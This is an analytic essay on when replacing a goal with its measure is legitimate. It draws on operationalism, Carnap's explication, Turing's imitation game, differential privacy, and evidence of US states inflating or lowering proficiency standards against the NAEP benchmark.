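| Keeps the old test and the old goal | 820 | 600 | 72% | 240 |
| Keeps the goal and finds a flawless test | 600 | 600 | 100% | 0 |
| Counts whoever passes as a reader | 820 | 820 | 100% | 0 |
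| Counts whoever reads or passes as a reader | 820 | 830 | 100% | 10 |

Telling a flawless test from a substituted goal requires knowing whether the test changed to match the goal or the goal changed to match the test. The share of passing pupils who can read can also fall without any drift. If 1,000 pupils took the original test without being drilled for it, and only 300 of them could read, about 70% of those who passed would be readers, because there would be more non-readers who could pass by luck. Comparing pass rates separately for readers and non-readers is safer.

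Pupils who can read but fail the test, or who pass but cannot read, are the ministry's evidence that the test is not tracking its goal. Suppose that in the following year the number of children who can read drops to 400 while the number who pass stays at 820. A ministry that still wants children to read can find out that at least 420 of the passes are false. A ministry that has replaced that goal with passing the test will report 820 successes, the same as last year, and by its own definition the report will be correct.

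Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, reads Goodhart's law as applying only to proxies for things that policymakers can't observe directly. This narrow reading helps to explain why the law is of so little use in this case. A thermostat targets the same temperature it measures, so targeting doesn't make the measure less reliable. Similarly, anyone trying to eradicate smallpox can safely count infections. Davies therefore advises targeting the thing you care about rather than something you believe is related to it. A ministry that wants children to read should follow this advice, but one that now cares about passes is already following it when it targets passes.

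Setting G equal to T need not weaken a goal. It already excludes ten pupils who can read, and a harder exam could make the goal stricter. If 400 of the 600 readers passed and no one else did, the redefinition would admit no new pupils and exclude 200 who can read. João describes the swap as one for a weaker formulation. Weakening isn't part of the definition of substitution, but it is probably the usual result, since people under pressure to report success have little reason to choose a harder goal.

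In application capture, the G a person professes differs from the G she applies. For the academic with the citation counts, only the applied G has become equal to T. She still has an error signal, because she could notice that her most cited article taught nobody anything. She could then correct herself using the values she already professes, without being persuaded to adopt new ones.

### Whether the property is gone

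João claims that when a measure completely replaces a goal, no underlying property remains. This is wrong for reading but may be right in other cases, depending on whether the word, the goal or the property changed. Each can change without the others.

Changing only the word is nearly harmless. The ministry's statisticians might call anyone who passes the test a "reader" because it makes a shorter column heading, while the ministry still pays inspectors to find out who can read. If the goal changes, the ministry stops acting on what inspectors report, and children who can't read may get no help. That is serious, but it doesn't change whether any child can read.

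Only a change in the property itself could make it disappear. This happens with properties that exist by agreement. Being a chess grandmaster just means meeting the conditions set by the world chess federation. If the federation relaxes them, more people really are grandmasters, and a critic who says the newcomers aren't "true" grandmasters must be talking about something else, such as how well they play. It can also happen when a property depends on people pursuing it. If every member of a reading group comes only to add to a tally of books finished, their conversation about books will end.

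João's example of human flourishing could be of this second sort. He takes it from *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter on AI and human dignity that Pope Leo XIV published in May 2026. In his reading, the Pope argues that love and solidarity require vulnerability, because love consists partly in having something to lose. If that is right, people who engineered vulnerability away in pursuit of measurable capability would lose love too. The loss would come from the engineering, though, not from the redefinition of flourishing that encouraged it. Someone who remembered what "flourishing" used to mean could still say what was missing.

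João states the claim more accurately elsewhere in the same essay, where he writes that "the underlying property quietly stops being specified" and praises critics for insisting that the property still exists and is still distinct from the measurement. In a substitution, people lose the agreed standard that let them say the measure was wrong.

### Three signs of substitution

If G has moved to T, an outsider who can't read anyone's mind should still be able to find traces of it.

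Some results that used to count as failures will now count as successes. Where old records survive, this is easy to check by applying both definitions to the same cases and counting those whose result changes. In the classroom, 230 pupils go from failure to success. But many sensible changes have the same effect. If a ministry had left out blind children who read braille and then decided to include them, its list of readers would be longer and better.

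People will also reject a better measure as irrelevant. Suppose an outsider offered the ministry the inspector's reading check for free and promised that no budget would depend on it. Officials who want children to read would have every reason to accept. Those who decline may only be short of time or afraid of embarrassment, so the reason they give matters. An official who says "we can't spare the staff" may still hold the old goal, but one who says "that isn't what we mean by reading" does not. Application capture is harder to detect, because a captured official may welcome the check and still judge schools by the pass count, so it helps to watch how she uses the results.

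Finally, when a measure has replaced its goal, no result counts as failure so long as the score holds up. One can ask the ministry what it could learn about the children, other than a lower pass count, that would persuade it that its reading programme had failed. If it can't name anything, that suggests the test has become the goal. Health officials counting smallpox infections might not be able to name anything either, but their goal is sound because infections are what they want to eliminate, and they would welcome a more accurate count. So this sign means little until someone has also offered the organisation a better measure and seen how it responds.

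Even together, these signs show that a goal has changed more reliably than they show that it has changed for the worse. Two of them would appear in Nguyen's own climbing. After he gave up the difficulty scale, he counted an easy climb done gracefully as a success, though it would have counted for little before. If someone had offered him a more accurate difficulty scale, he could reasonably have called it irrelevant. He could still fail by climbing clumsily. But he had replaced his goal, and he presents the change as an example of what people should be free to do.

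## The view that redefining a goal is normal and often right

Nguyen replaced one climbing goal with another and was happier as a result. Scientists make similar changes whenever they revise a definition. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish, and astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Few people think either group abandoned its original purpose.

Two quite different arguments support the idea that redefining a goal is normal. The first is that a concept is nothing more than the procedure people use to measure it, so there is no underlying property that a new definition could leave out. The second is that people begin with something real but vague in mind, and must replace it with something exact before they can pursue it properly.

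### Concepts as measurements

The American physicist Percy Bridgman had practical reasons to worry about measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before him. Every existing gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways to measure the pressures he reached.

In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) proposed that a concept is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". To know what the length of a house is, one needs to know how to lay a rod along it repeatedly and count. Surveyors measure large plots differently, by sighting along beams of light and calculating distances from the angles. For Bridgman, these procedures define two concepts, and strictly speaking each should have its own name. Physicists could use the word "length" for both because nobody had yet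 found a difference between the results, but he thought this convenience might one day do more harm than good.

Bridgman took the lesson from Einstein. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, without asking how anyone would find out. Einstein asked, and found that whether the events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought that physicists who tied their concepts to operations would have been ready for this.

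In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Boring had reasoned similarly about people: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and meant to keep it only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though the line is often read as a boast. He also thought that people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on another because of a common factor, which he compared to the power that drives different machines. He therefore believed, at least partly, that the tests measured something beyond test performance itself.

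### Can a test be wrong?

If a concept is just a measuring procedure, the ministry's reading test and the inspector's unfamiliar page measure two different properties, so neither misclassifies the 240 pupils on whom they disagree after the drilling. No one can improve the ministry's test either, because a revised version would define a new property instead of measuring the old one better. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that scientists would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, and would lose the simple, unified account of the world they were seeking.

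Bridgman replied that critics were assuming what they needed to show. Two procedures may well measure one thing, but experiment has to settle that, and they should at least agree wherever both apply. In the classroom example, the test and the inspector's page agreed on 910 of the 1,000 pupils before the drilling and on 760 after it. An operationalist could have defended using the word "reading" for both in the first year, and would have had good reason to stop in the second. He can therefore detect that something has changed, but he can't say that the ministry's test got worse, because on his view neither procedure is the standard for judging the other.

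Agreement may also be less informative than Bridgman's reply suggests. *Operationism again* points out that a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around his belly might both read 37. The match means nothing unless some shared concept connects the two instruments.

An eighteenth-century example suggests where that connection can come from. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, but no existing thermometer would work because mercury vaporised and glass melted in them. He noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures and based a scale on that. He later converted this scale into Fahrenheit and got 21,877 degrees for one of his furnaces. His figures also put the melting point of cast iron more than 5,000 degrees above the heat at which iron can be welded. The chemist John Frederic Daniell did not believe this, because iron hot enough to weld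 must already be starting to melt.

Daniell based this objection on what people who worked with hot metal already knew, so he did not need a better thermometer to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a concept gets its meaning from many activities besides measurement, and that a measure can be judged by how well it fits with them. A reading test can be judged in the same way. Children who can read follow written instructions, laugh at the right point in a comic and find the right bus. If children who pass the test can't do such things, the test is flawed, even if no inspector has ever tried another one.

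Bridgman later conceded that his remark about concepts and operations went too far when taken out of context. But even his strictest version does little to justify what the ministry did. It changed the operation used to decide who counts as able to read but kept the old word for the result, and Bridgman wanted a new name in such cases.

Boring's article describes the confusion that followed when psychologists reported army test results as "mental ages". The average for Americans was about fourteen, and the public was alarmed by talk of "a nation of fourteen-year-olds", although the figure meant only that scores on these tests stop rising at about that age. Boring pointed out that some competent army surgeons had scored badly. He wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence", but thought it was too late to change it.

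### Carnap's explication

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher who worked in Vienna and later in the United States, did not reduce concepts to measurements. He thought that many everyday concepts were too vague for some of the purposes people had for them. His remedy, explication, was to replace them with exact ones that could do the same work. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, sets out Carnap's four criteria using the replacement of "warmer", judged by touch, with "temperature":

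- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature.
- *Exactness*: explicit rules govern its use. For temperature, the rules refer to thermometers.
- *Fruitfulness*: it helps people to state general laws. Temperature appears in the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume.
- *Simplicity*: the rules for using it, and the laws it appears in, are no more complicated than they need to be.

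Two concepts can be similar even if they cover different things. Carnap wrote that "considerable differences are permitted", and his example was the whale, which most people once called a fish. Biologists could say more about the animals in each group once they had reclassified it as a mammal. He also did not think a vague concept has only one correct replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, different replacements can coexist for different purposes, and people can go on refining them.

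An explication can also reveal that a vague word had two meanings. Scientists often say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. Carnap distinguished evidence that makes a hypothesis likely, with a probability above some threshold, from evidence that makes it more likely than before. Suppose a positive test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 15%. The result confirms the disease in the second sense but not the first, because the patient still probably doesn't have the disease. Hempel had shown that some natural assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced the absurdity to mixing the two senses, which he had done himself in places.

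Carnap would probably have found the ministry's definition of reading unfruitful and rejected it. "Has passed the test" is exact and simple, and it agrees with the old definition for 760 pupils out of 1,000, which might be similar enough if the new concept were much more useful. But it is less useful, because a teacher who assumes that children who pass can follow a written instruction will be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

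This verdict depends on what counts as fruitful. Pinder considers Carnap's account too narrow, because the new definition of "planet" led to no laws but still gave astronomers a principled way to classify objects. He proposes that a concept is fruitful if it serves the aims for which someone introduced it. This fits scientific practice better, but if officials introduced their definition in order to report progress, the ministry's definition would count as fruitful too. Carnap's criteria can show whether a new concept suits a purpose, but not whether the purpose is good, which is the question in dispute about the ministry.

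### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the British philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that someone puzzled by an ordinary concept gets no help from a scientific one. To replace the concept, he wrote, is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject." He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder argues that most replies miss the reasoning behind the slogan, and reconstructs that reasoning with the example of a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is mistaken. It seems to follow that the plate is neither, which is hard to believe. If philosophers drop "warm" and "cold" and talk only about temperature, the puzzle can't arise, because a thermometer will show that someone has misjudged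 the plate. But they have only stopped using the words in which the original argument was stated. They haven't explained what was wrong with it or why it seemed convincing.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices of tissue uses a microtome, a precision cutting instrument, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems came from vague language, so that nothing worth answering was lost when they disappeared.

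Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, defends Carnap's method but finds his pocketknife analogy inadequate. Nobody criticises the bacteriologist, because his problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's puzzled person does want to understand the ordinary concept. Maher's better reply is that an exact concept can help answer the original question if people return to that question afterwards. Trying to state the question exactly may expose an ambiguity. If the new concept has matched the old one in other cases, an answer about the new concept gives some evidence about the old one. And a proof that uses the exact concept can sometimes be translated back into ordinary terms and checked for plausibility.

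His own example is the claim that finding an F that is G, such as a black raven, makes it more probable that all Fs are G. When he tried to make this claim exact, he noticed that whether it is true depends on what else one already knows, which the original claim had left out. He proved that the exact version is false when one knows nothing else, then showed that the proof still makes sense in ordinary words.

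All of this requires keeping the old concept in use. Pinder therefore distinguishes *partial* explication, in which people introduce the new concept alongside the old one, from *full* explication, in which they also stop using the old one for the purpose at hand. He concludes that Strawson's charge succeeds only against full explication, and only when the original puzzle cannot be restated with the new concept.

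Strawson was concerned with philosophical puzzles, but the distinction matters just as much for goals. A mother might ask whether her son can read and be told that he passed the test. If the ministry has kept "can read" and "passed the test" as separate concepts, she can ask how often children who pass can read, and learn that 72% of them can. If officials now use "can read" to mean "passed the test", they will tell her that he can read, which answers a different question from the one she asked. Maher stresses that Carnap wanted the new concept to replace the old one only in the contexts it was designed for. Physicists can talk about temperature at work and still call their soup cold at home.

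### Turing replaces his question

In one of the best-known examples, Turing (1950) replaced his question in the first paragraph of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He began by proposing to consider whether machines can think. He argued that if he defined "machine" and "think" by how people normally use the words, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He therefore chose another question that was "closely related to it" and that he could state in relatively unambiguous words.

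The new question concerns a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. People have since played many versions with other rules.

Turing also admitted that the two questions could have different answers, since a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was so unlike human thought that it lost the game. He thought this objection was strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play well. The new standard is therefore stricter in one respect, because it may exclude machines that think. Critics have worried more that a machine could play well without thinking at all. Some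 argued that only a conscious machine could think, and Turing replied that by the same standard nobody could be sure that other people think.

Strawson could still say that Turing had changed the subject, and Turing would probably not have denied it, since he wrote later in the paper that the original question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he did not define thinking as success in the game, so a reader who thinks the original question has a meaning can still ask it. Turing expected that by the end of the century, educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. If he was right about the use of words, then even when someone openly replaces a question, the meaning of the old term may later change without anyone announcing it.

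### The case for a weaker goal

The strongest case for lowering a standard comes from data privacy. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a demanding goal for statistical databases, such as those built from a census or health survey. Nobody should be able to learn anything about a person with access to the database that they could not have learned without it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed in 2006 that no useful database can guarantee this. In her example, a person's exact height is sensitive information, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who already knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up that average and work out her height, even if her own record was never in the database.

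Withholding data about Lithuanian women would not solve the problem, because a similar remark could involve any statistic. In simplified form, the argument is that a useful database must give answers that depend on the data, so at least two possible versions of the data would tend to produce different answers. Someone who already knows that one of these two versions is correct can use the answers to judge which it is, and will learn something about each person whose record differs between them. Preventing this for every possible kind of background knowledge would require answers that don't depend on the data at all.

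Dwork and her colleagues proposed a weaker goal, *differential privacy*. It limits how much difference any one person's record can make to the answers. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for one person's record, let A be the procedure that produces the answers, with some randomness built in, and let S be any set of possible answers. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

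Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is chosen in advance, and a smaller ε gives more protection. Suppose a woman fears that an insurer will refuse to cover her because of what a health survey reveals, and the chance of this is 10% if she stays out of the survey. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so taking part can raise the chance to at most about 11.1%. The formula also holds with the two databases swapped, so the chance can't fall below about 9.0%.

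The usual way to do this is to add random noise. Adding or removing one pupil changes the number of readers in a school district by at most one. To publish that number with ε = 0.1, a statistician can add a random error, positive or negative, with an average size of about 10. If 600 pupils can read, the published figure will typically be around 590 or 610, which is accurate enough for most purposes but reveals very little about any one child.

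This goal is much weaker than the original. The disclosure of Gross's height no longer counts as a failure, because it would have happened whether or not she was in the database. Dwork also gives the example of a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. He is worse off, and his insurer has learned something about him, but differential privacy doesn't protect him because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him.

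The guarantee is also weaker for groups. If a family of five takes part together, a 10% risk that depends on all their records can rise to about 16.5%. Repeated releases weaken the guarantee too. Ten separate releases, each with ε = 0.1, can add up to an ε of 1, which could raise the 10% risk to 27%.

Replacing Dalenius's goal with differential privacy is a strict weakening, in the sense used for the ministry. A database that met Dalenius's goal against every kind of background knowledge would give answers that don't depend on the data, and such answers are differentially private for any ε. Many databases that fail Dalenius's goal are differentially private too. Yet statisticians and computer scientists mostly regard the change as progress.

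### What made the weaker goal acceptable

Three features of the change help explain why. First, Dwork had a proof that the old goal was unattainable, so nobody could suspect her of giving up merely because it was difficult. Second, the loss was stated, and anyone who understands the formula can work out what it fails to protect. Third, the new standard has its own name, and "privacy" still means roughly what it did. Someone in Gross's position can say without contradicting herself that a differentially private database invaded her privacy.

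The ministry's redefinition meets none of these conditions. Boring did better by saying openly that his definition was narrow, but he kept the old word and regretted it. Turing said what his new question left out, and he did not redefine "think". He argued that the old question was too unclear to be worth answering, but did not prove it unanswerable. His argument is a weaker reason to replace the question than a proof would be, because it will not persuade people who find the question clear enough.

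Requiring proof that the old goal is impossible before every change of goal would be too strict. Nguyen could have gone on climbing harder routes, and scholars could have kept the definition of democracy that ignored the power of armies. The requirement makes most sense when the new goal is easier to meet and the people choosing it are judged by the results. Even then it may be too demanding, since a health service that could eliminate a minor disease only by closing its cancer wards would be right to settle for less. But it is easier to claim that a goal would require too much sacrifice than that it is impossible, and the claim is much harder for an outsider to check.

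The three conditions are also not enough to make a change right. Dwork's proof rules out the old goal but doesn't determine how much weaker the new one should be. The definition of differential privacy allows any value of ε. At ε = 5, the woman's 10% risk could in principle rise to over 99%, and the database would still count as differentially private. The US Census Bureau used a slightly looser version of the guarantee for its 2020 census and set ε at 19.61 for the figures used to draw voting districts. The Bureau published this value and met all three conditions, but at 19.61 the formula guarantees almost nothing. The protection in practice may be far better, because the formula describes the worst case.

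The people who choose the new goal may also not be the ones who bear the loss. In differential privacy, raising ε gives researchers and officials more accurate figures but gives the people in the database less protection. Stating the loss lets the people in the database object, but only if they understand the formula and someone is required to listen.

A more careful ministry could meet the conditions too. It could show that no school system can teach every child to read, since a few have impairments that make it impossible. It could report that 230 pupils passed but can't read, and call its new goal "the pass rate". This would be honest and much better than what the ministry did in the example. But those few children would justify only a slightly lower reading target, and the ministry would have used them as a reason to stop aiming at reading altogether. If it then sent its inspectors home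 to save money, the figure of 230 would soon be out of date, and parents couldn't find out whether it had grown.

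## Does the property survive when the standard is lowered? School tests and hunger targets

João's claim that a completed swap leaves nothing to measure can be tested wherever an official goal changed but somebody kept measuring the old way, as happened with American school tests and world hunger targets. Each American state set its own standard for proficiency in reading and mathematics. Governments promised in 1996 to halve world hunger, and over the next five years they twice changed what they meant by halving.

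### A law that left its main word undefined

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required US states to test pupils every year from grade 3 to grade 8, roughly ages 8 to 14. According to the Congressional Research Service's *K-12 Education*, the goal was for every pupil to be "proficient" or better by the end of the 2013–14 school year. A school that missed its yearly targets two years in a row went on a list of schools needing improvement and faced sanctions, as the Institute of Education Sciences' *National Assessment of Title I* (2008) explains.

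The Act did not specify what a proficient pupil had to be able to do. Each state chose its own tests and set its own pass mark, so for federal purposes a proficient pupil was one who had passed the state's test. Congress began with the kind of definition that the ministry in the classroom example ended up with. A state could therefore report more proficient pupils without teaching anyone to read better, either through drift or by lowering the pass mark.

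The same law also guaranteed an audit measure by requiring every state to take part every second year in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that began in 1969. NAEP tests a sample of pupils and produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher gains nothing by drilling for it. Scores run from 0 to 500. In grade 4 reading, a pupil needs 208 to reach Basic and 238 to reach Proficient, and these thresholds have stayed the same since the early 1990s (Yee and Cramer, 2026, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*). Proficient means competence with challenging material, which is more than most people mean by working at grade level.

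### Gains that stayed on one test

Some states had attached rewards to test scores well before the Act, as Kentucky did in the 1990s with a test called KIRIS. Education Week (1998) reported that teachers could earn bonuses totaling millions of dollars statewide if scores rose, and that schools risked outside intervention if they did not. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) described gains in every subject, the largest in reading and mathematics.

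In a 1998 RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether higher scores on the state's test meant that pupils had learned more. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average pupil above roughly 77% of those who took the test two years earlier. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) did not improve over the same period. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the gains on KIRIS were around four times as large.

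The stakes were higher in Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how officials judged teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people called the improvement the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains on TAAS with those on NAEP. It divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores to compare tests with different scales.

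Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.13 in reading on NAEP and 0.31 on the state test. Pupils of colour gained 0.15 on NAEP, but on the state test they gained more than white pupils did, and one group gained 0.49. Reading was improving across the country too. Texas stood out in only one of the three comparisons that Klein and colleagues made with the national trend, fourth-grade mathematics. NAEP suggested that those pupils had learned a good deal, but the state test showed much larger gains, so real learning and drift can happen in the same classrooms at the same time.

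The two tests also gave conflicting results on inequality. On NAEP, the reading gap between white and black fourth-graders in 1998 was a full standard deviation, slightly more than in 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half as large and shrinking, which Texas officials celebrated. Klein and colleagues did not claim to know why the results differed. They thought it plausible that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time on test preparation, since the state released its questions each year and the next year's looked much the same. They also suspected that the state test was too easy for some strong pupils, whose scores had no room to rise.

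Klein and colleagues' other evidence was weaker. They gave three further tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test was almost unrelated to its average on a different mathematics test (correlation 0.02). The schools all came from one part of Texas, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them. They were right to be careful, because Lorence, in *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, used data on all eligible pupils in the state and found that the state test agreed moderately to strongly with another published test, for schools as well as for pupils.

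Lorence's finding resolves the worry about the 20 schools but doesn't explain the gap between the gains. If coaching added ten points to every school's average, the schools' order and the test's correlation with any other test would stay the same. A test can rank schools well in any single year, and its scores can still overstate how much all the schools have improved.

Audit measures can also mislead. Kentucky's average in fourth-grade reading on NAEP rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain of 5.9 points. But Wise reanalysed the data and pointed out that the share of pupils left out of the calculation had also risen, from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the additional pupils would have scored 40 points below the average, including them would cut the gain to about 3.8 points, which is less than twice its standard error of 2.1 and so not statistically significant. In *The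 Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, Haney checked the Texas results against a test of readiness for college. The share of pupils who passed all its parts fell from 65.2% to 43.3% between 1994 and 1997, while more pupils were passing the state's exit test. A change in who took the college test could explain some of the fall.

Once the Act applied everywhere, federal statisticians could look for the same pattern nationwide. For states that kept comparable tests between 2005 and 2007, they compared state-reported progress with progress on NAEP in two subjects and two grades, making 88 comparisons. The two measures agreed in 42. States reported more progress than NAEP in 27 and less in 19, which is only mild evidence of inflated scores. The imbalance was much greater between 2007 and 2009. Depending on the subject and grade, state results differed from NAEP in 22 to 26 of 40 states, and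 in 17 to 22 of those the state results were more favorable.

### Fifty pass marks on one scale

To find out whether states were also lowering their standards, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency that runs NAEP, placed every state's pass mark on the NAEP scale. Schneider (2007), then the NCES commissioner, called the core of the method "quite simple" in *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards onto the NAEP Scales*. Suppose 70% of a state's fourth-graders pass its reading test. The statisticians find the NAEP score that 70% of the state's pupils reached. If that score is 241, it is the NAEP equivalent of the state's pass mark. The lower the equivalent, the easier the state's standard.

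In 2009, the highest state pass mark for grade 4 reading (Massachusetts) was 64 points above the lowest (Tennessee) on the NAEP scale, according to NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2011). That is more than twice the distance between NAEP's Basic and Proficient levels. In 35 of 50 states, a pupil could be rated proficient in reading by the state while scoring below Basic on NAEP.

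Parents could have learned little by comparing states' published pass rates. Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin (2009), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*, calculated that the difficulty of the standards explained about 70% of the variation between states in the share of pupils who passed. States with tougher standards did not reliably have better readers. The difficulty of a state's standard explained only about a tenth of the variation in the share of pupils reaching NAEP's Proficient level in grade 4, and less in grade 8.

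NCES acknowledges a serious flaw in the method: it produces an answer even when the two sets of numbers are unrelated. It would convert the percentage of pupils with brown hair to a NAEP score. NCES therefore checks whether the same schools do well on both tests, and flags states where they don't. In 2009, the correlation between schools' results on the two tests was at least 0.7 in roughly half the states for reading and in more than half for mathematics.

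Even when the two tests measure similar things, the mapping can make drift look like a lower pass mark. In the classroom example, drilling raised the pass rate from 65% to 82% but left reading unchanged. Statisticians would have to look lower on the audit scale for a score that 82% of the pupils could reach, so the pass mark would appear to have fallen even though it hadn't changed.

Andrew Ho, a Harvard testing researcher, made this objection when the 2009 study came out. He told Viadero (2009, *NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar*) that in most states "the actual cut scores [pass marks] haven't changed" and that scores on one test were rising faster than scores on the other. The figures partly support him. Among states that reported no substantial change to their tests between 2005 and 2007, the NAEP equivalent of the pass mark still moved significantly in 32 of 88 comparisons.

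The best evidence of a changed standard therefore comes from states that reported changing their tests or pass marks. The table counts each combination of state, subject and grade separately, so one state can appear up to four times.

| Period | NAEP equivalent fell | NAEP equivalent rose | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2007 | 26 | 12 | 20 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 5 | 21 | 8 |
| 2005 to 2009 | 40 | 25 | 14 |

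The 26 drops in standards between 2005 and 2007 occurred in 15 states. Maine, Oklahoma and Wyoming lowered their standards in both subjects and both grades, according to eSchool News' *Federal researchers find lower standards in schools* (2009).

### Why the marks moved

Schneider, who had left NCES by 2009, told Viadero that, with the 2014 deadline approaching, many states were "changing the bar so that a lot more students will become proficient". Arne Duncan, then the US education secretary, said in a statement carried by ENEWSPF (2009) that "we're lying to our children" about whether they were proficient. NCES itself did not make either accusation.

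Wyoming's testing coordinator gave a more innocent explanation: the state had replaced its whole testing system, which made 2005 and 2007 "apples and oranges". The old test had set a high standard for schools to aim at, with no consequences for those that fell short. For the new one, panels of teachers considered what pupils in each grade should be able to do. Both accounts may be true. A state can easily keep a demanding standard while it is only an aspiration, but this becomes much harder once schools face penalties for missing it.

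But as the deadline came closer, more states raised their standards than lowered them. Between 2007 and 2009, increases outnumbered decreases by 21 to 5. If states had lowered their standards only to escape the deadline, they should have lowered them faster as it approached. Mississippi raised its grade 4 reading mark from the equivalent of 163 on NAEP to 210, which took it from the bottom of the range to just above Basic. Publicity may have contributed, since NCES had published its first comparison of the states in 2007 and campaigners for common national standards were using such figures. The record fits a weaker version of Schneider's story, in which officials prefer an easier standard when their schools are under threat, unless outsiders can see what they are doing.

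The later history is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. In 2013, among the 48 states with complete data, 26 set their grade 4 reading standard below NAEP's Basic level. Only one did in 2019, and two in 2022. Congress had replaced the Act in 2015 and dropped the demand for universal proficiency, so states had less reason to set a low standard. But many states had also adopted shared academic standards and shared tests in those years, and the mapping can't separate the effects of the two changes.

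Throughout these changes, people could still find out how well American children read, so João's claim fails here as it did in the invented classroom. The classroom example included an inspector from the start, but in the United States, Congress had to require states to take part in NAEP, and NCES had to leave the thresholds alone for three decades. If every state had only reported its own pass rate, a fall in standards would have looked like an improvement in schools.

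NAEP's fixed scale also can't determine what "proficient" should mean. NCES stresses in each report that NAEP's achievement levels are no more valid than the states' and that states need not copy them. By law, the levels are still used on a trial basis. An audit measure can show that a standard moved and by how much, but a state that lowers an impossible standard to a reasonable one will look the same on the NAEP scale as one that gives up on its goal.

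### Pass marks since 2023

Several states have changed their pass marks again since the pandemic. When New York's advisers set marks for new tests in 2023, they treated the lower results of 2022 as a new baseline. Wisconsin lowered its marks in 2024. Its education department said that the new marks reflected the state's own curriculum, whereas the old ones had followed NAEP. It also replaced the label "proficient" with "meeting" expectations. Illinois lowered its marks in reading and mathematics in 2025, arguing that the old ones had classed as not proficient some pupils who later did well in advanced courses and at college.

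Oklahoma handled its change worst. The state education department released the 2024 results without announcing that the pass marks had dropped, and the share of third-graders who counted as proficient in reading jumped from 29% to 51%. After a public dispute, the commission that sets the marks restored stricter ones the following year. Virginia's board of education voted in 2025 to raise the state's pass marks, after the governor complained of an "honesty gap" between Virginia's results and NAEP.

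The mapping shows some of these changes. Alaska also eased its standards before the 2024 tests. In 2022, Alaska, Oklahoma and Wisconsin had seven pass marks in NAEP's Proficient range. By 2024 all seven had fallen to Basic, according to NCES's *2024 preliminary findings*. There was no general decline across the country. Outside these three states, only 8 of the 28 marks in the Proficient range fell to Basic, and enough others rose into the range to keep the national total at 35 in both years.

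These comparisons are rough. NCES used a simpler method for the 2024 figures than for 2022, and the last time it published preliminary results, the final version reclassified 11 states. A mark close to a threshold can also cross it by chance. Two of the eight falls outside the three states were in Illinois, which had not yet changed its standards.

Illinois had a better argument than Oklahoma, and an outsider can check it. If pupils whom the old standard classed as not proficient succeed at college, then the old standard was a poor guide to college readiness, and lowering it corrected an error. The change would then be more like the revised definition of democracy than the ministry's redefinition of reading. To be convincing, the evidence would have to concern the pupils who scored between the new mark and the old one, because they could do badly at college even if pupils in general do well.

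### Three ways to halve hunger

At the 1996 World Food Summit in Rome, governments pledged to halve the number of undernourished people in the world by 2015. They estimated that more than 800 million people were undernourished. In the Millennium Declaration of 2000, they pledged to halve the *proportion* of people who suffer from hunger, and the proportion living on less than a dollar a day, by 2015. When UN officials turned the declaration into the Millennium Development Goals in 2001, they measured progress from 1990 instead of 2000.

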